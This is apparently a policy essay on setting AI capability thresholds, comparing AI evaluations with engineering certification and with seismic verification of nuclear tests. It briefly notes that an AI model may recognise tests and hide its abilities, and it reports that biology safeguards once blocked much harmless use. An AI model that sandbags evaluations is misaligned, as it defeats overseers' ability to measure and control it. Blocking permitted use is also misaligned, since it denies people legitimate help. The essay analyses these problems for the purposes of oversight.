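The trial found some signs of a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also broke the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. A statistical model of all the tasks together estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but the researchers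 had not planned it in advance.

Biologists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the trial's internet group and 27% of its AI group to finish, a 2.25-fold increase in the success rate. Both figures were too high, but the ratio might still be right, because 2.25 lies within the trial's interval. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A regulator with a threshold at twofold uplift could not have decided from the main result whether these AI models had crossed it.

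The AI models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, so a regulator relying on benchmarks alone would probably have expected a larger effect. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark questions, which experts write in technical language, do not reflect the difficulties a novice faces. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

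Elicitation may also have been weak. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped.

The participants used AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. Most were available by June 2025, and GPT-5 arrived during the trial. By December 2026 they were well over a year old and several generations behind. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The result is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but it gives no upper bound for newer models or for trained biologists.

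### When AI models outgrow the tests

Testers can estimate an upper limit on an AI model's ability only if they have tasks that it fails, and it is hard to keep finding such tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human time) that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and that public AI models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, AI models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, so comparing them with those people no longer shows the limit of the models' ability.

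Tasks with checkable answers leave out a good deal, so METR's update added open-ended tasks that require judgement, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. AI models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks is thus weak evidence that a model could choose a good research direction, whether for medicine or for a weapon. People have to score open-ended tasks by hand, which makes the results slower to produce and more open to dispute.

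Estimates also become imprecise near the limit of a test. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly all the tasks, and METR had few long ones that could distinguish a very able model from a moderately able one. If a law had set a threshold at 24 hours, the same result would have been compatible with a model far below or far above it.

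Such estimates also depend on how researchers analyse the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this dependence grew as AI models solved more of the tasks. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

The reanalysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) looked at errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could really be about 4 or 23 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A rule based on how fast horizons grow would be less sensitive to such errors than one based on a fixed number of hours,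 but it would not measure how capable a particular AI model is.

Safety margins are hard to set on the time-horizon scale because equal ratios can represent unequal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. A threshold set at a tenth of the dangerous horizon would leave a much smaller margin if that horizon were 30 minutes than if it were 5 hours.

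Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting task design. A government could afford this, but if AI keeps improving at the current rate, it would soon need longer tasks again.

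Outside evaluators also have limited time and access. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days to run a few tests through an interface. METR based its conclusions mainly on background information about earlier models and material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the published summary. Such a review can catch inconsistencies in the developer's account, but it depends heavily on the developer's honesty. It also falls far short of the months of expert testing needed before a model's failure to show a dangerous capability would be persuasive evidence that it lacks one.

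### Deciding without a clear answer

The 2025 Singapore Consensus, written by an international group of AI researchers, found that tests cannot yet rule capabilities out. The results above support that finding. But a regulator still needs evidence to base decisions on, and the most direct evidence available is a test that elicits a model's capabilities well, used with a safety margin. A test also doesn't have to show that a model lacks a capability if the rule treats an uncertain result as a reason for caution.

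Anthropic applies this approach to its CB-1 threshold. The company finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic training to make known weapons, so it treats the model as if it could. The safeguards include classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous requests, controls on who can get exemptions, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic thinks the remaining risk is low but not negligible.

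The company has partly adopted the same approach for CB-2. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the decision on CB-2 as much less clear than for earlier models. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold but still expanded its biology safeguards. It kept them for Mythos 5.1 and, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for that model too. So in practice there is a level between CB-1 and CB-2, where a model is close enough to the higher threshold to justify extra precautions.

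Precautions of this kind can block harmless use. When safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of one of Anthropic's recent top models, flagged a biology question, the system switched to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August 2026 update reduced these switches by about 85% in testing, and that people asking about laboratory results or symptoms were among those who benefited. The original safeguards had evidently blocked a lot of harmless use. Anthropic could correct this within months, but it could not undo the release of a dangerous ability.

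Outsiders have mostly agreed with the decisions on CB-2 but have criticised the evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* accepts that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but notes that the decision may have rested on fewer than ten experts. It estimates that people doing the RNA task had two to ten times the resources the AI model had, so a larger budget might have raised the model's score. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its conclusions on biological and chemical weapons. These weaknesses are serious because each could hide an ability that the test is meant to rule out.

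Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and again judged that it had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to write scientific plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for plans written with Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still made frequent errors of judgement.

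Mowshowitz agrees that such a modest improvement probably did not take the model over the threshold, but doubts that this method would catch a sudden advance before it happened. Someone might find a way around the model's weaknesses, and Anthropic has not explained what score would have changed its decision. The doubt seems justified, since a 16-hour test gives limited information about what a determined team could achieve in a year. Anthropic itself reports that better prompting and supporting software partly corrected Mythos 5.1's faults, although the model still lacked original ideas after persistent effort.

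The developer also writes the threshold and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updates to the thresholds for new weapons and for automated AI research. A developer may have good reasons to update a threshold, but decisions about two AI models are harder to compare if the definition changes between them.

The threshold for automated AI research has caused a sharper dispute. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a developer meets it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic concluded that this had not happened with Mythos 5.1, but said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy.

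According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it, and Mowshowitz also rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 does not trigger it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot easily settle the matter.

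An estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 does not show whether the true figure is above or below 2. In biology, Anthropic treated similar uncertainty as a reason to act as if the model had crossed the lower threshold, but it did not do so for AI research. A law that relied on tests like these would have to state in advance whether the developer must show that its model is below the threshold or the regulator must show that it is above.

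## When do engineering regulators accept calculation in place of a test?

Engineering regulators accept a calculation when a company can show that the same method has correctly predicted the results of comparable tests. The company bears the burden of proof, so if the evidence is unclear, it has to test or redesign. The amount of testing varies by field. Airliner manufacturers usually have to test a real wing by bending it. Nuclear operators rely mainly on computer predictions because nobody can stage a full accident in a power station. Designers of ordinary buildings usually test only the materials.

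### Aircraft structures

US regulations require an airliner's structure to carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds without failing. Under section 25.307 of the aviation rules, a manufacturer may use analysis to prove this only if the structure is of a kind "for which experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise it must run tests.

The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, sorts structures by how closely they resemble ones that manufacturers have already tested:

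- **New structure** differs so much from tested designs that existing methods do not predict its behaviour adequately. It typically needs tests up to the ultimate load.
- **Similar new structure** resembles a tested design and typically needs a limited amount of extra testing.
- **Derivative structure** is nearly identical to a tested design, so the earlier tests may be enough.

A heavier version of an existing aircraft could count as derivative if it has thicker parts and larger fasteners but the same materials and layout. Changing the spacing of a wing's ribs might require more tests, because engineers would have to rework much of their finite element model. This is a computer simulation that divides the structure into small pieces and calculates the forces on each. For complex modern aircraft, the FAA considers such simulations reliable only when full-scale tests have validated them.

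A manufacturer can also rely on tests alone. But the test specimen may contain stronger metal than the average aircraft, so the FAA requires higher test loads for parts with no backup to carry their load. It accepts a 15% increase for metals.

In February 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 test airframe in Toulouse until they broke at about 1.45 times the limit load, 3.3% short of the requirement. AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that both wings cracked between the engines, with the tips more than 24 feet (7.3 metres) above their normal position, and that the calculations had estimated the point of failure to within 3%.

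Airbus had left no room for an error as small as 3%. Its engineering chief, Alain Garcia, said the calculations had already shown "no margin at ultimate load" after a programme to save weight, according to HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests* (2006). The factor of 1.5 could not cover the error, because the law required the wing to reach the full 1.5. A designer who aims for exactly that figure needs a further allowance for calculation errors.

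Airbus fitted strips to the stringers, the stiffeners that run along the wing, instead of breaking a second wing. Flight International quoted Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, as saying that the test "will not be redone". According to a report reposted in *A380 modification because of the test results*, the strips added 30 kg to wings Airbus had already built. Phil Hamblin, head of A380 wing engineering, told Kingsley-Jones that the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had reviewed the company's analysis and approved its approach, but had not yet approved the interim modifications.

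The most detailed account of how Airbus then proved compliance is a contributor's post in Hermano Lobo's forum thread *The A380 wing* (2007). Airbus reportedly used the broken wing to measure the error in its calculations, then redesigned the weak area until the calculated strength exceeded 1.5 times the limit load by at least that error. With an error of 0.05, for example, the calculated strength would have to be at least 1.55 times the limit load. A forum post is weak evidence, but *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*, by a safety researcher, also reports that Airbus strengthened the structure without repeating the test. The FAA's later guidance permits this after a failure below the ultimate load, depending on how well the engineers understand the failure and whether the test data can validate their analysis.

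Another contributor asked why Airbus had to break the first wing if it could certify the reinforced one by calculation. The reply was that that test had supplied the data that made the calculation credible.

Even a successful wing test relies partly on theory, because engineers calculate the loads that an aircraft will meet. If that calculation is wrong, a structure can still pass a test at 150% of the calculated load. US rules therefore require manufacturers to check their methods for calculating loads against flight measurements, unless they show that the methods are reliable. Twenty years after the A380 test, EASA (2026) issued a safety directive about some fairings under the aircraft's wing, after flight tests led to the discovery that air loads at the back of the wing differed from those considered at certification.

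Airbus has since tried to give simulation a larger role. It still bent the A350's wing to the ultimate load in December 2013, but it recorded the strains through more than 10,000 channels and compared them with its computer models (AviTrader, 2014). *The assessment of Smarter Testing for credibility and maturity* (Harris, 2019) sets out the company's aim of certifying structures mainly by virtual testing, with physical tests serving chiefly to validate the simulation. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020) proposed guidance on using simulations to certify structures.

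Calculation is less established for predicting how an aircraft will fly. Alonso, who co-wrote a NASA-sponsored guide to certification by analysis, told Aerospace America that for many required conditions, predictions are not accurate enough to replace flight tests, and that nobody knows their margin of error.

### Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes, but the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. An emergency system must flood the core before the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, gets too hot. The US rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46), requires the operator to calculate what would happen after pipe breaks of various sizes, up to a complete break in the largest pipe. The calculated cladding temperature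 must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), and the rule also limits oxidation and hydrogen.

The legal limit applies to the calculated temperature because there is no accident in which to measure the actual temperature. This makes the rule one of the clearest examples of model-based certification.

The rule exists largely because experiments discredited earlier calculations. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on Semiscale, a mock-up of a reactor with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. In several tests, steam swept nearly all the emergency water past the core and out through the break, which the computer programs of the time had not predicted. The tests removed much of the reason to trust the calculations, although they did not prove that a real system would fail, because Semiscale was much smaller and simpler than a power reactor.

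The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, set an interim limit of 2,300 °F in 1971. At its public hearing, which ran from 1972 into 1973, the Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics challenged the industry's evidence. The final rule of January 1974 lowered the limit to 2,200 °F and prescribed how to do the calculation.

The prescribed method is known as Appendix K. According to the NRC (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over in 1975), it has about 40 required or acceptable features and was originally the only option. The eCFR's *ECCS Evaluation Models* gives the details. Among other things, an operator must assume that:

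- the reactor had been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for errors in the instruments;
- fission products give off 1.2 times as much heat as a 1971 standard predicts;
- the most damaging single failure of emergency equipment has occurred;
- in the most common type of reactor, the core gets none of the emergency water injected while steam can still sweep it out through the break.

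The last assumption puts the Semiscale result into law. The first two are multiplied together. If a reactor is licensed at 3,000 megawatts and the standard puts decay heat at 3% of that, the expected decay heat is 90 megawatts, but Appendix K requires the operator to assume 1.02 × 3,000 × 0.03 × 1.2, or about 110 megawatts.

Appendix K also limits where operators can apply formulas fitted to experiments, such as those for the point at which boiling water stops cooling a fuel rod effectively. The computer program that runs the calculation must check that conditions stay within the range each formula's developers specified.

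Engineers later came closer to reproducing a real accident with the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) reactor in Idaho. Its nuclear core produced up to 50 megawatts of heat, about a sixtieth of the output of a large power reactor. Its operators deliberately caused a series of coolant losses between 1978 and 1985. In the first large-break test with the nuclear core, in December 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than predicted, partly because water wetted it again within seconds of the break. Researchers then disputed whether the thermometers on the outside of the fuel rods had helped to cool them. Later tests in West Germany, using a full-sized vessel without nuclear fuel, indicated that more emergency water would reach the core than the small mock-ups had suggested.

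The Semiscale tests exposed a gap in the theory but were a poor guide to the size of the effect in a full-sized reactor. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they use small models to forecast the abilities of large ones.

By 1988 research had reduced the uncertainty enough for the NRC (1988) to add a second option. An operator may use a realistic calculation if it compares the method with experiments, estimates the uncertainty and shows "a high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits. An NRC guide describes acceptable ways to estimate the uncertainty, and the agency's staff have treated a 95% probability as high enough.

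One common method is to run the calculation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. If at least 5% of possible outcomes broke the limit, the chance that 59 runs in a row would all stay below it is at most

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If all 59 of an operator's runs stay below the limit, the operator can be 95% confident that at least 95% of outcomes would too. The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on an AI model's success rate after a series of failures, and it has the same weakness. If the computer program leaves out an important process, as the early ones did, all 59 runs will leave it out.

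In 2000 most operators were still using Appendix K, according to the NRC. That year the agency relaxed the 2% allowance for operators who could show that their instruments were more accurate. For example, a plant that measures its power to within 0.6% can assume 1.006 times its licensed power instead of 1.02. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000), an independent body, reviewed the change.

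Operators must also report errors they find in an approved calculation. If corrections change the calculated temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C), the operator has 30 days to report them and propose a schedule for reanalysis or other action. The sizes of the corrections are added regardless of direction, so corrections of +30 °F and −25 °F count as 55 °F, although the net change is 5 °F. This is presumably because two large errors are evidence of an unreliable method even if they offset each other.

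### Building codes

Building designers rely on calculation more routinely, because they use familiar materials in familiar ways. Europe's structural standards, the Eurocodes, handle uncertainty with partial safety factors. The designer multiplies each load by one factor and divides the strength of each material by another. The recommended load factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the weight of a floor, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as people and furniture. Countries can set their own values.

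Suppose steel bars hold up a floor that weighs 100 kilonewtons (about 10 tonnes) and may carry another 100 kilonewtons. The design load is

1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 100 = 285 kN

The steel has a characteristic strength of 500 newtons per square millimetre, meaning that about 95% of samples are at least that strong. The factor for reinforcing steel is 1.15, so the designer counts on only 500/1.15, or about 435. The bars therefore need a total cross-section of 285,000/435, or about 655 square millimetres, compared with 400 without the factors.

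The overall margin in this example is about 1.64. It would be about 1.55 if the load were all permanent and 1.73 if it were all variable, because designers can predict a floor's weight better than what people will put on it. For ordinary buildings, the Eurocodes aim for a nominal probability of structural failure of about 1 in 14,000 over 50 years. Code-writers use this figure to choose consistent factors. It is not a forecast of how often buildings will collapse, partly because it leaves out gross human error. The Sleipner A oil platform, for instance, sank in 1991 after a faulty stress calculation.

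The basic standard, EN 1990, also allows "design assisted by testing", for example when no adequate method of calculation exists. The designer has to allow for having run only a few tests. For a strength that varies roughly along a bell curve, a standard formula is

Xₖ = m × (1 − kV)

Here Xₖ is the strength that the designer may treat as characteristic, m is the average test result and V is the standard deviation divided by that average. The number k depends on the number of tests and on whether the designer already knew V from earlier experience. The table applies the formula to a new type of connector with an average strength of 100 kilonewtons and a V of 10%.

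| Number of tests | Characteristic strength if the variation was already known | Characteristic strength if estimated from these tests alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81 kN | 66 kN |
| 5 | 82 kN | 77 kN |
| 10 | 83 kN | 81 kN |
| 20 | 83 kN | 82 kN |

A manufacturer with three tests and no earlier experience of the product has a third deducted from the average strength. Prior knowledge reduces the deduction to less than a fifth, which helps the manufacturer more than running a few more tests would.

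EN 1990 also describes how to calibrate a theory with tests. Engineers compare each specimen's predicted strength with its measured strength, then use the average error and the scatter to set the safety factor. If the scatter is too large, they can add a missing variable to the theory or divide the specimens into groups whose members behave alike.

### Would AI forecasts and evaluations qualify?

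All three fields have theories with known mechanisms and stated ranges of validity. Engineers check the theories against experiments and leave a margin sized to the uncertainty, and someone other than the designer can review the work. AI forecasts and evaluations only partly meet these conditions.

Scaling laws do not describe a mechanism, but that alone would not disqualify them, since reactor calculations also contain fitted formulas. Reactor calculations, however, combine those formulas with equations for the conservation of mass, energy and momentum, which hold even when the formulas are badly fitted. Scaling laws have no such equations to constrain them, and there is not even an agreed formula for predicting practical ability from loss. Evaluators can test an AI model without a theory of how it works, but they still need a theory that connects test scores to harm.

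Some scaling laws have a rough range of validity, such as the hundredfold gap in compute that Schaeffer and colleagues found for school maths problems. A regulator could copy the range checks in Appendix K and reject any forecast that goes beyond that range. However, conditions other than compute also have to stay the same. A forecast fitted to AI models trained with little reinforcement learning may fail for a model trained with a lot of it, even at the same compute.

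A new generation of AI model would usually count as new structure under the FAA's definitions and need full testing. The derivative category might suit a lightly modified version of a model that evaluators have already tested thoroughly. But the size of a change is a less reliable guide to its effect in AI than in a wing. For example, better supporting software made GPT-4 Turbo far more successful at exploiting software flaws without any change to its weights.

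Researchers have checked scaling laws against experiment for loss and ordinary benchmarks, but apparently not for dangerous abilities. AI regulators have an advantage over nuclear regulators because evaluators can test the actual AI model once it exists, whereas nobody can melt down a power station to check a prediction. Evaluators cannot do this before training, so if training itself could be dangerous, AI regulators are in a position closer to that of nuclear regulators.

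A regulator could use the Eurocode method to set a margin for AI forecasts. The regulator would compare past forecasts with outcomes, measure the average error and the scatter, and widen the margin if there were few comparisons. The margin would have to be much wider at present, because Costa found so few AI systems with public figures for both compute and practical ability. The method also assumes that the next AI model will resemble earlier ones as closely as one batch of steel resembles another. Heim and Koessler's tenfold buffer in compute is not based on measured forecast errors, though it may still be sensible.

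Of the conditions, AI companies could meet independent review soonest, because it requires disclosure rather than new science. The NRC can demand a complete listing of a computer program, including its equations, its assumptions and the value of every parameter. By contrast, outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, and METR had to rely largely on Anthropic's own material when it reviewed Claude Mythos 5.1. The European Commission's new powers to demand information and run its own evaluations are closer to the NRC's.

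### Where the comparison with engineering fails

A wing test shows that a wing can carry a load, whereas a regulator who wants to exempt an AI model needs to know that the model cannot do something, such as carry out a cyberattack. If testers apply 150% of the limit load and the wing holds, they have direct evidence of safety, at least for that wing. A failed attempt to get a cyberattack out of an AI model is much weaker evidence. The A380 wing's failure and an AI model's success are both informative because each gives a definite measurement.

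The nuclear rule is a closer parallel, since it also requires an upper bound. But regulators could list the accidents to consider. The worst pipe break the rule covers is a complete break in the largest pipe, and the drawings show that pipe's size. Nobody can identify the most effective prompt, tool or team of users for an AI model in the same way.

Engineers can describe wind with statistics from past weather because a storm is no more likely to strike a building whose designer made a mistake in one joint. Attackers, however, look for weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards, and one who finds a way around them can use it repeatedly and share it. The probability that somebody eventually succeeds may therefore be high even when a random attempt is very unlikely to work.

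Under the same load, a beam bends as much in a laboratory as it would in a building. Manufacturers can program some products to detect a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and Mahran's theorem implies that answers alone may not expose a model that hides its ability. Repeating the test, the usual engineering remedy, does not help if the model behaves the same way every time.

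Copies of an AI model have identical weights, so evaluators need no equivalent of the FAA's 15% allowance for variation in metal between aircraft. But they do need to allow for later changes to the copies, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, whereas an airline cannot redesign a wing without approval.

Engineering regulators have also had more time. Fourteen years passed between Appendix K and the rule that allowed realistic calculations, and reactors changed little enough in that period for experiments from the 1970s to remain relevant. The time horizons that METR measures for AI models now double every few months. If AI research took as long as the nuclear programme, it would validate its theory on models no longer in use, and the theory would apply to newer models only if it described something that stays the same from one generation to the next.

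## What happens when a theory's parameters are wrong?

If a theory's parameters are wrong, a threshold based on it will be too high or too low, and regulators may not notice until somebody measures the regulated quantity directly. Such measurements usually make a wrong constant easy to correct. Omitting a variable causes a more lasting error, because no choice of constant makes up for it. Compute thresholds for AI have both wrong constants and omitted variables.

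### The loss of the Sleipner A platform

On 23 August 1991, engineers in a Norwegian fjord were lowering the concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform, to float the deck into place above it. A wall gave way, water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and imploded. Within two months the owner, Statoil, blamed design errors (*Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*, Oil & Gas Journal, 1991). *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

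The wall enclosed one of 32 small triangular spaces between the base's hollow cells. These spaces filled with seawater, so their walls had to withstand pressure that increased with depth. The designers used a finite element simulation to calculate the shear, the force that pushes one part of a wall past another. The simulation underestimated the shear stress by about 47%, so the true stress was about 1.9 times the calculated stress. A safety factor of 1.5 can compensate for an underestimate of at most a third.

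The designers also overestimated the wall's strength. Their formula, from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, overstated how much compression helps a wall resist shear. By the code's method, the wall would fail at a pressure of 120 metres of water, but it failed at about 65 metres. It needed to withstand 70 metres during the operation, or 105 metres with a safety factor of 1.5.

The design software checked thousands of places in the structure and flagged the critical ones for engineers to examine by hand. It did not flag the ends of these walls, because the calculated shear was too low and the calculated strength too high. The designers left out steel links there that would have let the wall withstand about 20 metres more water, and formal quality checks also missed the mistake.

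Engineers could not just thicken the walls, because the base had to float. Statoil also could not wait for corrected software, because it was losing perhaps $1 million a day in gas. Engineers designed the replacement by hand, using methods from 20 years earlier, and fitted the deck to it in April 1993. Collins and colleagues recommend always checking the computer's results with such simple calculations.

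### How a formula from Nevada inflated Soviet bomb tests

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. From March 1976, it limited underground weapons tests to a yield of 150 kilotons of TNT. American officials had no access to the Soviet test sites, so they estimated yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, gives the general formula:

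M = A + B log₁₀ Y + bias correction

M is the seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of ground motion, and Y is the yield in kilotons. Researchers fit the constants A and B to explosions of known yield, and the bias correction accounts for differences between test sites. Most of the known yields came from Nevada, where the deep rock is hot and perhaps partly molten. It absorbs much of the energy of P waves, the compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The rock under the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits P waves strongly. An explosion there therefore produced a larger magnitude than one of the same yield in Nevada.

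*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the relationship between yield Y and magnitude M for large Nevada explosions as log₁₀ Y = 1.25M − 4.95. A change of 0.1 in the magnitude, or in the bias correction, multiplies the estimated yield by 10^0.125, or about 1.33. If the correction were too small by 0.1, a Soviet test at exactly 150 kilotons would look like a 200-kiloton violation.

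The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had magnitudes of about 6.2. The table shows how the estimated yield of such a test depends on the constants.

| Formula | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|
| Nevada formula, no correction | 630 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, correction of 0.2 (US government's choice in 1977) | 355 kilotons |
| Nevada formula, correction of 0.45 (Evernden and Marsh) | 173 kilotons |
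| Formula for the Soviet site, M = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ Y | 150 kilotons |

The last formula is from *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991). Its slope is almost the same as Nevada's, which is 0.8 in this form, so nearly all of the difference comes from the constant.

Evernden and Marsh write that the government chose a correction of 0.2 despite evidence at the time for at least 0.4, and never explained why. The government later raised the correction, but in March 1987 the Reagan administration still told Congress that several Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty. Doubts about measuring Soviet yields also helped keep the Senate from ratifying the treaty.

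Seismologists had found the error without visiting the site. Rayleigh waves travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared yield estimates for 33 Soviet explosions and found that the uncorrected P-wave formula gave values three to four times higher than Rayleigh waves did. The ratio was about the same for large and small explosions, as one would expect if only the constant were wrong.

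The Office of Technology Assessment also separated this systematic error from random error. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but so did about as many American tests. If a country tests at exactly the limit, random error alone will put about half of the estimates above it. Averaging reduces random error. Three independent methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 give an average accurate to within a factor of about 1.5. But if all three methods use a constant from the wrong site, the average will still be wrong.

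### The joint experiment of 1988

The two governments settled much of the dispute by measuring yields on site. In August and September 1988 each country observed an explosion at the other's test site, as Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990) report in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*. The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and instruments at the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened. A larger bomb produces a faster shock wave, so engineers could calculate the yield from the wave's speed and the properties of the rock.

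According to a newspaper report cited by Sykes, the American team measured 115 kilotons for the Soviet explosion and the Soviet team measured 122. The official figures were still secret in 1991. Priestley and colleagues estimated 118 kilotons from a different seismic wave, called Lg, recorded within 750 kilometres of the site. They used a formula from Nevada, which worked at the Soviet site because Lg waves largely avoid the hot rock.

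The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment with leading to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. Sykes concluded that all the tests at the main Soviet site up to mid-1988 were consistent with the limit, although the estimates could not rule out a breach of 10% or less. The constant varied even within that site, where the magnitude for a given yield differed by 0.145 between the south-western and north-eastern parts, enough to change a yield estimate by a factor of 1.5.

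CORRTEX relied partly on theory, since it required assumptions about the rock, and officials put its accuracy at a factor of 1.3. But its errors had little to do with the absorption of seismic waves, so it could reveal a mistake that adding more seismic stations of the same kind would not have revealed. Seismologists could also apply the corrected constant to explosions nobody had measured on site. Testing a few AI models thoroughly could help a regulator in the same way, if the other models resembled them.

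### How researchers corrected the scaling laws

Scaling laws have also had wrong parameters. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large AI model on a little text or a smaller one on more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) estimated that the best number of weights grows in proportion to C^0.73, where C is training compute. Following this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

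Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the exponent should be about 0.5, so model size and training text should each grow about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher took roughly the same compute, but had 280 billion weights and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests, scoring about 67% on the MMLU knowledge benchmark compared with Gopher's 60%.

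A threshold of 100 billion weights would have covered Gopher but exempted Chinchilla, the more capable of the two. A compute threshold would have treated them alike. But a regulator who used models like Gopher to estimate how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute could be would still have set the compute threshold too high.

An error in an exponent matters more the further a forecaster extrapolates. The model sizes implied by the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents differ by a factor of 1.7 if compute grows tenfold, and by a factor of 4.9 if it grows a thousandfold. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted weights. The team left out the weights that convert tokens into numbers. These make up a much larger share of the weights in small models than in large ones, so a fit to small models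 gave a misleading exponent.

Hoffmann and colleagues' paper also contained an error. They had estimated the best model size in three ways, and the third, which used the loss formula, gave a different result from the other two. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original coefficients fitted the data poorly and that the margins of error were implausibly narrow. Margins that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

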